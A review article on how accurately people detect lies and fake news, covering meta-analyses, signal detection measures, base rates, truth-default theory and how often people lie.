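# Human ability to detect deception and fake news: accuracy, cues, confidence and limits

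## How researchers measure whether people can tell truth from falsehood

Human deception detection is the ability of people to judge, without instruments, whether someone is lying to them. Psychologists have run experiments on it for decades. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents, the oldest from 1941. Newer research tests whether people can recognize fake news, meaning false content presented as news. This research grew quickly after the 2016 US presidential election, and *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 194,438 participants in 40 countries.

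Research on lie detection and research on fake news seem to give different answers. People judging whether someone is lying are right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People judging headlines are clearly better at telling true from false, though they also doubt many true ones. Many people draw practical conclusions from these limits, mainly that society needs automated detectors or that schools and platforms should teach media literacy, the skill of evaluating news and its sources. Whether either conclusion follows depends first on what the percentages measure.

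### Four questions that often run together

Someone deciding whether to trust a message may be asking whether the sender is lying, the claim is false, the source is unreliable, or a machine wrote the text, and these questions can have different answers.

Most of this research defines a lie as a statement that the sender believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on the sender's mind and only indirectly on the facts. A witness who tells the police that the getaway car was blue, and sincerely remembers it as blue, is not lying even if the car was green. A man who believes a shop is open but tells his brother it is closed, to keep him at home, has lied even if the owner happened to shut early. Intent matters in classifying news too. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same false statement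 about the war in Ukraine is misinformation when someone passes it on in good faith and disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. Because the wording alone does not reveal which it is, the paper uses "misinformation" for both.

A source's reliability is its record over many claims, so it doesn't establish whether any one claim is true. A gossip site that invents celebrity divorces may report a match score correctly, and a careful newspaper may print a wrong casualty figure.

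Judging whether a text is true is different from judging whether a machine wrote it, since a language model can write true sentences as easily as false ones. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, had 697 respondents judge tweets on topics such as vaccines and climate change. Twitter users wrote half of the 220 tweets in the pool, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote the other half. When asked whether a tweet was accurate, respondents scored 0.91 out of 1 on the false tweets and 0.78 on the true ones. When asked whether a person or a machine wrote it, they scored about 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, therefore used an independent scale for each question, one running from human to machine and the other from legitimate to fake.

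People's answer to one question can affect their answer to another. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. Labeling headlines "AI-generated" lowered participants' belief in them, even when the headlines were true, although participants did not take the label to mean "false".

### The standard lie experiment

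Researchers first recruit senders and tell them when to lie and when to tell the truth, usually assigning lies and truths at random. Because they gave the instructions, they know which statements are lies. They need this independent knowledge, called the ground truth, to calculate accuracy. For example, Lloyd, Deska and colleagues (2017) recorded 80 people talking about their social relationships for the *Miami University Deception Detection Database*. Each person told a positive truth, a positive lie, a negative truth and a negative lie, which produced 320 videos that other laboratories can show to their own judges.

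The judges then watch, hear or read the statements. They don't know the senders, have had no training, and decide on the spot with no polygraph, brain scan or recording to replay. They judge each statement to be a lie or the truth, or rate its honesty on a scale. In the typical study that Bond and DePaulo found, 41 judges assessed 16 statements from 16 senders, and a statement lasted 52 seconds. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the statements were lies, so the expected score for guessing is 50 percent.

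In some studies, participants both answer questions and judge other people's answers. Levine et al. (2021) describe a data set in which 50 people each answered eight short questions, such as their favourite holiday destination or their parents' occupation, four truthfully and four with a lie. Everyone then judged everyone else's answers without knowing that half were lies. The researchers excluded judgments that friends had flagged because they already knew the true answer, which left 19,348 judgments.

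Fifty judges who each assess one sender make 50 judgments. If they each watch 20 recordings, they make 1,000, and the average is much more stable. The number of senders matters even more. Levine et al. cite an estimate that senders differ from one another about seven times as much as judges do, because some people look honest when they lie and others look shifty when they tell the truth. An experiment with only two or three senders can therefore produce a very high or very low score that other laboratories will not reproduce.

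The design also excludes most of the ways people catch liars in ordinary life. The judge cannot check an alibi, call a third person or wait for evidence that contradicts the story, and judges themselves talked with the sender in only 33 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups. The experiment measures how much a stranger can tell from a short statement and the way it is delivered, which is a narrower ability than catching lies in ordinary life.

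### The standard news experiment

Studies of fake news use real headlines, so nobody has to lie for the experiment. Researchers take the false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes or PolitiFact and the true ones mostly from mainstream outlets. They show them online as plain text or in the style of a Facebook post with a picture. Participants either judge with a yes or no whether each headline is accurate, or answer a question such as "how accurate is the claim in the above headline?" on a scale, often from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). In the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled, the average participant rated about 20 items, and nearly every study gave each participant both true and false ones.

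Researchers usually measure discernment, the mean accuracy rating of true items minus the mean rating of false items. Pfänder and Altay also compute a scepticism bias, the error on true items minus the error on false items, because two groups with the same discernment can make different errors. They illustrate this with two imaginary studies. In the first, participants accept 50 percent of true news and 20 percent of false news. In the second, they accept 80 percent of true news and 50 percent of false news. Discernment is 30 points in both, but the scepticism bias is +30 points in the first study, where participants wrongly reject half of the true news, and −30 in the second, where they wrongly believe half of the false news.

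Ground truth is less certain in this design because it depends on the verdicts of fact-checkers, who choose which stories to check, and on which of those stories the researcher selects. Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, warn that the researcher's selection can determine a study's outcome and can reflect the researcher's own leanings. They recommend testing headlines on a separate sample first, as they did with 224 headlines. Some evidence supports their warning. In three papers in Pfänder and Altay's collection, researchers gathered headlines automatically from news outlets as they appeared, instead of using stories chosen by fact-checking sites. Participants in those studies were worse than average at telling true headlines from false ones, and they leaned towards believing headlines, while participants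 in other studies leaned towards doubting them.

People judging headlines can also use their knowledge of the world, which usually doesn't help people judging lies. Someone who follows politics has some idea whether a senator is likely to have resigned yesterday, but has little basis for judging whether a stranger is lying about a favorite holiday spot. A higher score for headlines than for lies therefore doesn't show that people read texts better than they read faces.

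### Percent correct, discrimination and response bias

Percent correct is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the ground truth. Bond and DePaulo compute it as the plain average of the percentage of truths and the percentage of lies that judges classify correctly. The figure is easy to understand, but Gehle and colleagues observe that someone who believes everything can earn the same score as someone who believes nothing. Counting only the fakes a person catches is even worse, because someone who answers "fake" every time catches them all.

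Signal detection theory lets researchers separately measure how well a judge tells truths from lies (discrimination) and how readily the judge answers "true" (response bias). It assumes that each statement gives the judge an impression of truthfulness, which may be weak or strong. Truths make a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so the truths and the lies form two overlapping bell curves. Discrimination, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations, a measure of spread. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold above which the judge answers "true".

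Both come from two observable shares. Let H be the share of truths that the judge calls true, and F the share of lies that the judge calls true. Then, as Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, set out for the case of headlines:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives the point, in standard deviations from the middle, below which that share of the curve lies. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, a share of 0.84 becomes about +1, and a share of 0.16 becomes about −1. If a judge calls lies true as often as truths, H equals F and d' is zero. A negative c means a leaning towards "true", and a positive c a leaning towards "false". (Some researchers treat the lie as the thing to detect and swap the roles. That reverses the sign of c and leaves d'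 as it was.)

Suppose two judges each assess 100 truths and 100 lies. Judge A gets 80 truths and 40 lies right, and so calls 60 lies true. A's H is therefore 0.80 and F is 0.60, with z values of 0.84 and 0.25. The difference between these z values is 0.59, and half their sum with the sign reversed is −0.55. Judge B gets 40 truths and 80 lies right, so H is 0.40 and F is 0.20, with z values of −0.25 and −0.84.

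| | H | F | Percent correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Judge B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 60 | 0.59 | +0.55 |

Judges A and B are equally good at telling truths from lies, but they would behave very differently as jurors. Judge A has a truth bias and lets most liars pass, while Judge B catches most liars but disbelieves most honest people. A third judge with the same d' and no bias would get nearly 62 percent right, the highest score possible at that d' when half of the statements are lies. A moderate bias therefore lowers percent correct only slightly, and percent correct alone does not show whether a judge is biased.

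A judge who makes no mistakes has an infinite d', so researchers adjust perfect scores slightly. If a judge gets all eight truths right, for example, one common rule replaces the share of 1 with 1 − 1/16. The usual formula also assumes that both bell curves are equally wide.

A single c also doesn't capture every kind of bias. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, distinguish a person's overall threshold from myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that suit one's views more readily than claims that don't. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, treat this bias as two thresholds in the same person, a low one for claims that suit their views and a higher one for other claims. The two thresholds can average to a c of zero even when the person is far from neutral.

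Discernment, the most common score in news studies, is the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false ones. It resembles d', but it can change when raters merely use the scale differently. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, compare this to essay marking. When Higham moved from Canada, where the average mark was about 70, to Britain, where it was nearer 62, he lowered his marks to fit, though his opinion of each essay stayed the same. In a model with true and false items one standard deviation apart, raters who spread their answers over a seven-point scale had a discernment score of 0.997. Raters who answered mostly 1 or 7 scored 2.180, though they were no better at telling true from false. Higham and colleagues prefer a measure that uses only the order of the ratings, which is roughly the chance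 that a randomly chosen true item is rated higher than a randomly chosen false one. This measure was nearly the same for both groups.

This objection is serious for small differences between studies and for claims that a lesson or game has improved discernment. It matters less for the broad result that readers can tell true headlines from false ones. Pfänder and Altay had only mean ratings for many of their studies. Where they had individual answers, they recalculated the results with d' and c, and their main findings held.

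### Base rates

The base rate is the share of items in a setting that are false. Laboratory researchers usually set it at one half, which makes chance accuracy easy to calculate. Outside the laboratory, it is usually much lower. Pfänder and Altay note that people read far more true news than false, and Hubeny and colleagues likewise assume that most information people encounter is true.

Suppose the two judges assess 1,000 statements, of which only 100 are lies, and judge exactly as before. Judge A is now right about 720 of the 900 truths and 40 of the 100 lies, or 76 percent of all statements. Judge B is right about 360 truths and 80 lies, or 44 percent. Their d' and c have not changed. A person who called every statement true would be right 90 percent of the time, more often than either judge, with no ability to tell truths from lies. The percentage correct in an experiment with equal numbers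 of lies and truths therefore cannot be used to predict how often people are right in daily life.

The chance that a single verdict is correct also changes. In the laboratory, judge A says "lie" 60 times and is right 40 times, or two times in three. Among the 1,000 statements, A says "lie" 220 times and is still right only 40 times, so more than four in five of the people A accuses are telling the truth. For this reason, Bond and DePaulo used only judges who had seen equal numbers of lies and truths when they calculated how often each verdict was correct.

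## How well people detect lies

Most statements about how well people detect lies, including the figure of 54 percent correct, come from numbers Bond and DePaulo published in 2006. They tried to collect every English-language experiment on the question up to September 2005 and found 206 documents, 73 of them unpublished. In these experiments, 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 people.

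Bond and DePaulo left out judges who had training, technical aids or instructions from the researchers on what to watch for, and judges who already knew the sender. They also left out senders and judges under 17, and experiments that contained only lies or only truths.

### The average and the spread around it

In 292 groups, people judged whether statements were lies or truths, and their mean accuracy was 53.98 percent. More than three quarters of the groups scored above 50 percent, but fewer than one in seven scored above 60. Group scores ranged from 31 to 73 percent.

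Bond and DePaulo attribute 45 percent of the variance between studies to chance in which judges took part. They estimate that the true standard deviation between studies is about 4.5 percentage points, so even with unlimited judges, accuracy would fall between 49 and 59 percent in roughly two thirds of studies. The extreme scores come from small studies. In the largest study, with 10,304 judgments by 161 people, accuracy was 54.3 percent.

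Average accuracy was nearly the same in unpublished experiments (53.8 percent) as in published ones (53.2 percent), so it is unlikely that journals distorted the overall average by preferring striking findings.

Bond and DePaulo could calculate accuracy separately for truths and lies in 207 groups of judges. The judges correctly classified 61.34 percent of truths and 47.55 percent of lies (usually quoted as 61 and 47), so they lean towards believing and miss slightly more than half of the lies. Groups that caught more lies also tended to misjudge more truths (the correlation between the two success rates was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the groups differ mainly in how suspicious they are and much less in how well they tell lies from truths.

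Newer studies have mostly found about the same average accuracy. Bond and DePaulo excluded child senders, who might be easier to read, but when Gongola, Scurich and Quas (2017) pooled 45 experiments in which adults judged children's statements, the adults were right 54 percent of the time. Levine et al. analyzed 19,348 judgments, nearly twice as many as in the largest experiment in the 2006 collection, and found 55 percent accuracy.

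Results still vary between individual experiments. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), unaided judges were right 46.5 percent of the time. When they accused someone of lying, they were right 40.8 percent of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. A single result like this is well within the range Bond and DePaulo found and is no reason to revise their figure. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes the 2006 data to examine truth bias and the effect of showing judges equal numbers of lies and truths.

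### How a tiny ability can also be a "medium" effect

Bond and DePaulo describe people's accuracy at detecting lies both as a percentage and as a standardized effect. The percentage is barely better than a coin toss, but the standardized effect is medium in size by the benchmarks they use, and larger than about 60 percent of the effects that social psychologists study. Both descriptions are correct because they express the same difference on different scales.

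The mean d' in these experiments is 0.24, which fits the coin-toss description. The average truth seems more honest than the average lie by only about a quarter of the standard deviation among single statements. When half of the statements are lies, a judge with this d' scores highest by putting the threshold halfway between the two bell curves, 0.12 standard deviations from each peak. About 54.8 percent of each curve falls on the correct side of that threshold, so 54.8 percent is the highest possible score. Judges in these groups scored 54.45 percent, so their bias lowers their accuracy very little.

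The "medium" effect is a Cohen's d, or standardized difference between two averages, of about 0.40. Bond and DePaulo take the average honesty that judges attribute to truths, subtract the average they attribute to lies, and divide by the standard deviation across judges. This standard deviation measures how much judges' averages differ from one another, and averages vary much less than single impressions do.

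Suppose every judge in an experiment has the same skill and calls 61 percent of truths and 52 percent of lies true. If each judge assesses 8 truths and 8 lies, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 17 points in the judges' percentages. Dividing the 9-point gap by that standard deviation gives a d of about 0.5. If each judge assesses 32 of each, the standard deviation falls to about 9 points and d rises to about 1.0. The judges are no better at spotting lies, and d', which measures that skill, is about 0.23 in both cases. Real judges also differ in how trusting they are, which increases the standard deviation and helps keep the actual d lower than in this example.

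The d of 0.40 therefore shows that the advantage over guessing is real, as Levine et al. argue when they object to rounding 54 percent down to chance. It doesn't show that anyone can rely on a single verdict. For a juror or an employer judging one person, the percentage is more informative, and it amounts to four more correct verdicts per hundred than guessing would give.

Bond and DePaulo's 2006 figure is also much lower than earlier estimates. Reviews of smaller collections, in which judges rated honesty on a scale, had found effect sizes (d) of 0.86, 1.07 and 1.14. The effect size was about 0.35 in the 107 groups that used rating scales in Bond and DePaulo's collection.

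### What makes lies easier or harder to spot

People's accuracy averages 54 percent, but they may do well in some situations and merely guess in others. Bond and DePaulo tested whether six conditions affect accuracy. Their best evidence comes from experiments that varied one condition and kept the rest the same. In the table, a positive d means that judges were more accurate in the condition named first.

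| Conditions compared within experiments | Comparisons | Difference in accuracy (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video / video with sound | 58 | −0.44 |
| Silent video / sound only | 34 | −0.37 |
| Silent video / written transcript | 10 | −0.28 |
| Motivated / unmotivated senders | 42 | +0.17 |
| Prepared / unprepared statements | 24 | −0.14 |
| Judge has / has not observed the sender before | 21 | +0.24 |
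| Judge talks with the sender / looks on | 10 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Experts / laypeople | 20 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The medium affects accuracy most. Judges who see a sender without sound are right 50.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. With sound alone they reach 53.0 percent, and with picture and sound 54.0 percent. People who read a transcript do better than people who watch silent video, and not significantly better or worse than people who hear the sender. Adding a picture to the sound made almost no difference in 47 direct comparisons.

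These results count against the influential proposal, made by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen in 1969, that liars control their faces well but give themselves away through their hands, legs and feet. Judges who saw only the face did indeed learn nothing from it (d = 0.01), but judges who saw only the body did no better (−0.15), and those who saw both did only slightly better (0.12). Only nine groups saw the body alone, so Bond and DePaulo regard the idea about the body as insufficiently tested. The results also raise doubts about model instructions for American juries, which ask jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

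When experimenters gave some senders a reason to succeed, judges told those senders' lies from their truths slightly more easily. Across the whole collection of studies, however, accuracy was about the same for motivated and unmotivated senders (53.9 and 53.4 percent). Motivation more consistently makes senders look less honest, whether or not they are lying. In silent video, judges believed 54 percent of unmotivated senders but only 47 percent of motivated ones. Motivation had no such effect on how honest senders sounded. An innocent person who badly wants to be believed may therefore look less trustworthy.

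Preparation helps liars a little at best. In experiments that varied preparation, planned statements were harder to judge and seemed more honest. In comparisons between different studies, however, percent correct was higher for planned statements.

Judges are more accurate when they are familiar with the sender. People who had observed a sender before judging were right 55.9 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for people who had not. The acquaintance was brief and made in the laboratory, and these judges were still wrong more than four times in ten.

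Talking with the sender makes people more trusting but doesn't reliably improve their accuracy. In five experiments, conversation partners judged senders more truthful than onlookers did, and across the collection, partners believed 65 percent of what they heard. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to call someone a liar just after speaking with them.

Professional experience seems to make no difference to accuracy. Bond and DePaulo defined experts as people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and job interviewers. In 19 studies, experts and laypeople judged the same statements, and the difference in accuracy was −0.025 (95 percent confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055). Even the upper end of that interval would be a negligible advantage for experts. When Bond and DePaulo compared experts and laypeople across different studies,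 experts were slightly more accurate (54.5 against 53.3 percent), but the gap shrank to half a percentage point after they adjusted for the other conditions. Experts believed fewer statements than laypeople, 52 percent against 56.

### Whether some people are far better than others

A group average of 54 percent could include a few people who are right nearly all the time. Bond and DePaulo examined this possibility in 2008, using 247 groups of judges from 142 laboratory studies. Short tests make such people hard to identify because they exaggerate differences between people. If everyone has a 54 percent chance of judging each statement correctly in a 16-statement test, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of more than 12 percentage points, so some people will score 75 percent without any special skill.

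According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, two psychologists devised a method for estimating how widely people's scores would range on an infinitely long lie-detection test, on which luck evens out. They applied it to 19,801 judges and found only small individual differences in accuracy. The best individual scores, about 75 percent, were no higher than the best that guessing would have produced among so many people.

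In the data that Levine et al. analyzed, 50 judges each made nearly 390 judgments, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points. Luck alone would produce about 2.5 points, so real differences between judges may be about a point or two. The standard deviation was much larger for how often judges answered "true" (9 points) and for accuracy from sender to sender (8 points). In the 2008 analysis, too, the sender mattered more than the judge, and judges more often believed liars who seemed credible than truth-tellers who didn't.

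Maureen O'Sullivan, a psychologist who worked with Ekman, disagreed. She and Ekman had been testing lawyers, police officers, therapists and others. Payne reported in *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it* (2004) that they had found 31 exceptional lie detectors, whom O'Sullivan called "wizards", among more than 13,000 people. Volunteers had watched up to three sets of videos in which people talked about, for example, whether they had stolen 50 dollars. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the scores.

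The number of high scorers that chance produces depends on the number of tests and the pass marks. Suppose 13,000 people each judge ten statements, with a 54 percent chance of being right about each one. About 260 of them will get at least nine right. If those 260 then take two more ten-statement tests with a pass mark of eight, about 44 will pass at least one, but only about 2 will pass both. Luck alone should therefore produce more than 31 wizards if they have to pass only one of the later tests, but far fewer than 31 if they have to pass both. A list of top scorers proves little until its members have repeated their performance on new material.

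Gary Bond (2008) showed students and law enforcement personnel videotaped statements by paroled felons, then retested the best judges. Two correctional officers who had been right more than 80 percent of the time in the first round were right 90 percent of the time in the second, and they did not lean towards judging statements as either true or false. This is better evidence of rare talent than a single high score, since a lucky score is unlikely to be repeated, but it concerns two people judging one kind of sender.

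O'Sullivan argued that researchers find skilled judges when they look in the right places. In her and Ekman's results, a minority of psychotherapists were good at detecting lies about feelings, and some police officers were good at detecting lies about crimes. Even if she is right, 31 "wizards" in 13,000 people is about one in 420, too few to change the average noticeably. A court or company would also have to find them through long, repeated tests before it could use their skill.

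### Whether laboratory lies are too trivial

Critics have long objected that students who lie about a film or a holiday have little to lose, so they feel little fear or guilt and show few signs of lying. If so, the 54 percent accuracy rate applies to small lies told on request, and people may do much better at judging a suspect who faces prison. Wright Whelan and Wheatcroft (2017) argue that police are poor at detecting low-stakes lies but consistently able to detect high-stakes ones.

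Bond and DePaulo answer that researchers have already followed up such objections by studying murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies in criminal interrogations. They say accuracy has rarely moved more than a few points from 50 percent, and that reports of 70 percent are usually based on a small number of statements. The 2008 analysis also found that judges were no more accurate with highly motivated liars, such as crime suspects, than with students pretending to have stolen money.

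*Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (2009), by O'Sullivan and colleagues, reviews 23 studies of 31 police groups in eight countries. Groups that judged high-stakes lies, meaning lies that involved the liar personally or carried substantial rewards or punishments, were significantly more accurate than groups that judged low-stakes lies. But the groups watched different recordings, which may have differed in much besides the stakes. Some of the police studies used real interviews with suspects, and researchers were not allowed to show those recordings to laypeople for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the officers were skilled or the liars were easy to catch.

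In *High stakes lies*, 70 police officers and 37 other people watched the same 36 videos of people lying or telling the truth in a real situation with extremely high stakes. The police were right 72 percent of the time and the others 68 percent. The observers' consensus was correct for 92 percent of the videos, or about 33 of the 36.

This result is hard to attribute to a small sample, because 107 observers judging 36 videos make 3,852 judgments, close to the roughly 4,000 at which Levine et al. expect averages to settle. Success rates of 68 and 72 percent also imply a d' of at least 0.9, nearly four times the laboratory average. Most of the gain seems to come from the videos, since people with no police experience did nearly as well as the officers.

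It is less clear why accuracy was higher with these videos. High stakes may make liars give more away, as the critics expect. The choice of cases may also have raised accuracy. Researchers can use a real case only if other evidence has settled who was lying, which may favor clumsy liars over skilled ones who were never caught. Experiments that assign lies at random avoid this problem, but they can't have people commit a serious crime such as murder and then lie about it. The evidence shows that accuracy can exceed 54 percent for some kinds of lie. It gives little support to the idea that the police have a special talent for detecting lies, and one set of 36 videos can't establish how often people catch serious liars in general.

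Timothy Levine, first author on the study of 19,348 judgments, and his colleagues raised another objection to laboratory research besides the one about stakes. They argued that the usual experiment gives the judge too passive a role. According to Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, they contrast a judge who waits for signs of lying with a real interrogator, who asks strategic questions to draw out the truth.

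Bond and DePaulo also have reservations about the experiments, which make every participant lie, including people who hardly ever do. In ordinary life, people differ widely in how readily they lie, and others may know whom to distrust. Judges in the experiments also learn nothing about motives, whereas a juror can discount an expert witness after hearing that one side paid for the testimony. They also cite a 2002 study by Park, Levine and colleagues, who asked people how they had discovered a lie. Few had noticed anything in the liar's behavior at the time. Most said they found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

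## Truth bias and the share of statements that are lies

In the studies Bond and DePaulo collected, judges called about 57 percent of statements true, although in most experiments only half were. Because lies are rarer in daily life than in the laboratory, this tendency to believe may serve people better than their laboratory scores suggest. Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which he set out in a 2014 article, starts from this point. The defense lawyer Targow (2020) reproduced the article in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, filed with the Supreme Court of California in a murder appeal.

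### The claims of truth-default theory

Levine argued in 2014 that people presume others are honest because they depend on cooperation and could not cooperate if they had to check everything they heard. Families, religions and legal systems discourage lying, so people need a reason to lie, and they usually tell the truth when it doesn't keep them from getting what they want. Because most messages are honest, a listener who presumes honesty is usually right but can occasionally be deceived.

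In Levine's truth-default theory, truth bias and the truth default are different things. Researchers can measure truth bias from judges' answers. The truth default is a proposed state of mind in which a listener believes the sender without considering that they might be lying. Asking "lie or truth?" in an experiment ends that state, so Levine expects people to believe others more in daily life than in the laboratory. Bond and DePaulo suspect the same.

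David Clare and Levine tested whether people think about honesty when no one has asked them to. Participants took part in interviews or watched them, then listed what they had been thinking. Some of what they heard was false or implausible. Among those who had not yet been asked to judge honesty, fewer than 5 percent mentioned it. Truth-default theory predicts this result, although people may have passing doubts that they don't write down.

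According to the theory, listeners become suspicious only in response to a strong enough trigger, such as an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else. They need more evidence to conclude that the sender is lying, and if none turns up, they eventually go back to believing.

The best evidence concerns motives. In three experiments, Levine and two colleagues found that judges believed nearly every confession but more often doubted denials, which a guilty person has an obvious reason to make. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* (CBCA is a method of scoring a statement's content) reports an experiment with three statements about sexual harassment. Most participants who had no background information judged all three true. Telling participants that there was no motive to lie made little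 difference, presumably because they already assumed there was none. Telling them about a motive made them more doubtful, except when the statement was of high quality.

The theory also explains why accuracy is slightly above 50 percent. Levine proposes that a few people lie so badly that almost anyone notices, while most people seem equally honest whether or not they are lying. He calls the evidence for these transparent liars circumstantial.

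### How often people lie

The claim that most messages are honest depends on surveys in which people report their own lies. In an older diary study by DePaulo and colleagues, students recorded an average of 1.96 lies a day and non-students 0.97. Readers often took such averages to mean that nearly everyone lies every day.

People differ greatly in how often they lie, which the averages don't show. When Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans how often they had lied in the past 24 hours, the most common answer was zero. *A few prolific liars in Japan* (Daiku, Serota and Levine, 2021) found an average of 2.96 lies, but 37.4 percent of participants reported none, and 11.1 percent told 59.3 percent of all the lies. Those figures imply that the frequent liars told about 16 lies each on average and everyone else told 1.4. In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics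 and strategies of self-reported good liars*, the average was 1.61 lies, 39 percent of participants reported none, and six people told 38.5 percent of the total. *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)* (Levine, 2025) cites seven more studies from five continents that found the same kind of distribution.

People may misreport their lies, especially if they lie often. *From vulnerability to duplicity* offers a partial check on these reports. Participants who reported more serious lies also cheated more on a word puzzle, but the correlation was only 0.15. A survey of a single day also can't distinguish a habitual liar from someone who had an unusual day.

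Another difficulty is that the surveys measure how many lies people tell, while the theory depends on the share of statements that are lies. If a person makes 200 statements in a day and two are lies, the base rate is 1 percent. The number of statements people make is uncertain, but one or two lies a day would amount to a tenth only if a person made just 10 to 20 statements. The surveys also provide little information about the base rate in settings such as police interviews or disputed insurance claims, where people have much stronger reasons to lie.

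### The veracity effect and the Park-Levine model

Judges identify truths more accurately than lies (61.3 versus 47.6 percent in Bond and DePaulo's collection). In 1999, Levine, Hee Sun Park and Steven McCornack named this pattern the veracity effect, because whether a statement is true predicts whether judges will classify it correctly. A tendency to believe statements is enough to produce the effect. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication in which people who were generally more trusting believed more statements but were no better at detecting lies.

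Park and Levine turned the effect into a formula in 2001:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

A judge with average laboratory scores who hears 900 truths and 100 lies is right about 552 of the truths and 48 of the lies, or 60 percent of all statements. The judge calls 396 statements lies, but only 48 of them, or 12 percent, are lies. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of lies and for a person who believes everything.

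| Share of statements that are lies | All verdicts correct | Accusations correct | "True" verdicts correct | All verdicts correct if the person believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 12% | 91% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 49% | 92% | 12% | 10% |

Bond and DePaulo's measurements when half the statements were lies are close to the middle row. In 187 groups of judges, 55.8 percent of "lie" verdicts and 54.1 percent of "true" verdicts were correct.

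Between the top and bottom rows, the share of accusations that are right changes by 80 points, but the judge's overall accuracy changes by only 11, because the judge's accuracy on truths (61.3 percent) is not far from the accuracy on lies (47.6 percent).

The last column describes a person in the truth-default state who never becomes suspicious. This person judges every truth correctly and every lie incorrectly, so accuracy depends on whether the messages are honest, as Levine (2021) points out in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*. The formula implies that believing everything is more accurate than the average judge when fewer than about 45 percent of statements are lies, and that doubting everything is more accurate when more than about 54 percent are. Unaided judgment is therefore more accurate than both rules only in a narrow range around the base rate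 that researchers usually choose.

### Whether judges adjust to the setting

Bond and DePaulo estimate that accuracy is about 60 percent where almost nobody lies and 48 percent where almost everybody does. The calculation assumes that the share of truths judges believe and the share of lies they believe are each the same in every setting. Bond and DePaulo state this assumption but doubt it, because people have some idea where lies are common and liars have some idea where people are trusting.

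Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the formula by varying the share of statements that were lies in three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest statements, and the average effect was large (r = 0.61). Accuracy rose this way whether judges talked with the sender or only watched, and whether the two were friends or strangers.

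Park and Levine disagree with Judee Burgoon, who argued, together with David Buller, that people in live conversation can sense when someone is deceiving them. If they can, a change in the base rate should matter less in conversation. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* sets out the disagreement. The three experiments favor Park and Levine on this point, since the straight-line pattern held in conversation too.

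To find out whether judges adjust to the share of lies, researchers must also change what judges expect. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson told people that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the speakers would be truthful, and asked for moment-by-moment judgments as each person spoke. The percentage people were given influenced their judgments early in each statement.

In studies of factual claims, people adjusted only partly to the share of true statements. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, either 30 or 70 percent of the statements were true. In the first study, participants called 42 percent of new true statements on matters they didn't know about "true" when the base rate was 30 percent, and 49 percent when it was 70 percent. In two further studies the difference was about 11 and 15 points, much smaller than the 40-point difference in the base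 rate. These statements had no sender who might be lying, so the result is only indirect evidence about lie detection. If judges of lies adjust to a similar degree, the table's overall accuracy figures for 10 and 90 percent are somewhat too low, but an accusation is still much less likely to be correct where lies are rare.

### Rival explanations of truth bias

#### The gravity of the accusation

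Bond and DePaulo attribute truth bias to a double standard in which people excuse their own lies as small practical necessities but regard other people's lies as serious moral failings. In a study they cite, students rated being a liar the least desirable of 555 personality traits. Calling a statement a lie implies that the sender is a liar, so judges avoid doing it. Judges also expect liars to look anxious and ashamed, but few do, because most have already excused their own lies. As a result, judges believe many lies.

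The best support for the double standard comes from the experiments in which conversation partners believed senders more than onlookers did. Both heard the same person, so the difference seems to come from the judge's relationship with the sender. Bond and DePaulo also note that the professional judges in their collection, who believed senders less often than laypeople did, were usually judging people outside their own group. However, Bond and DePaulo treat the double standard as an assumption and did not design their analysis to test it.

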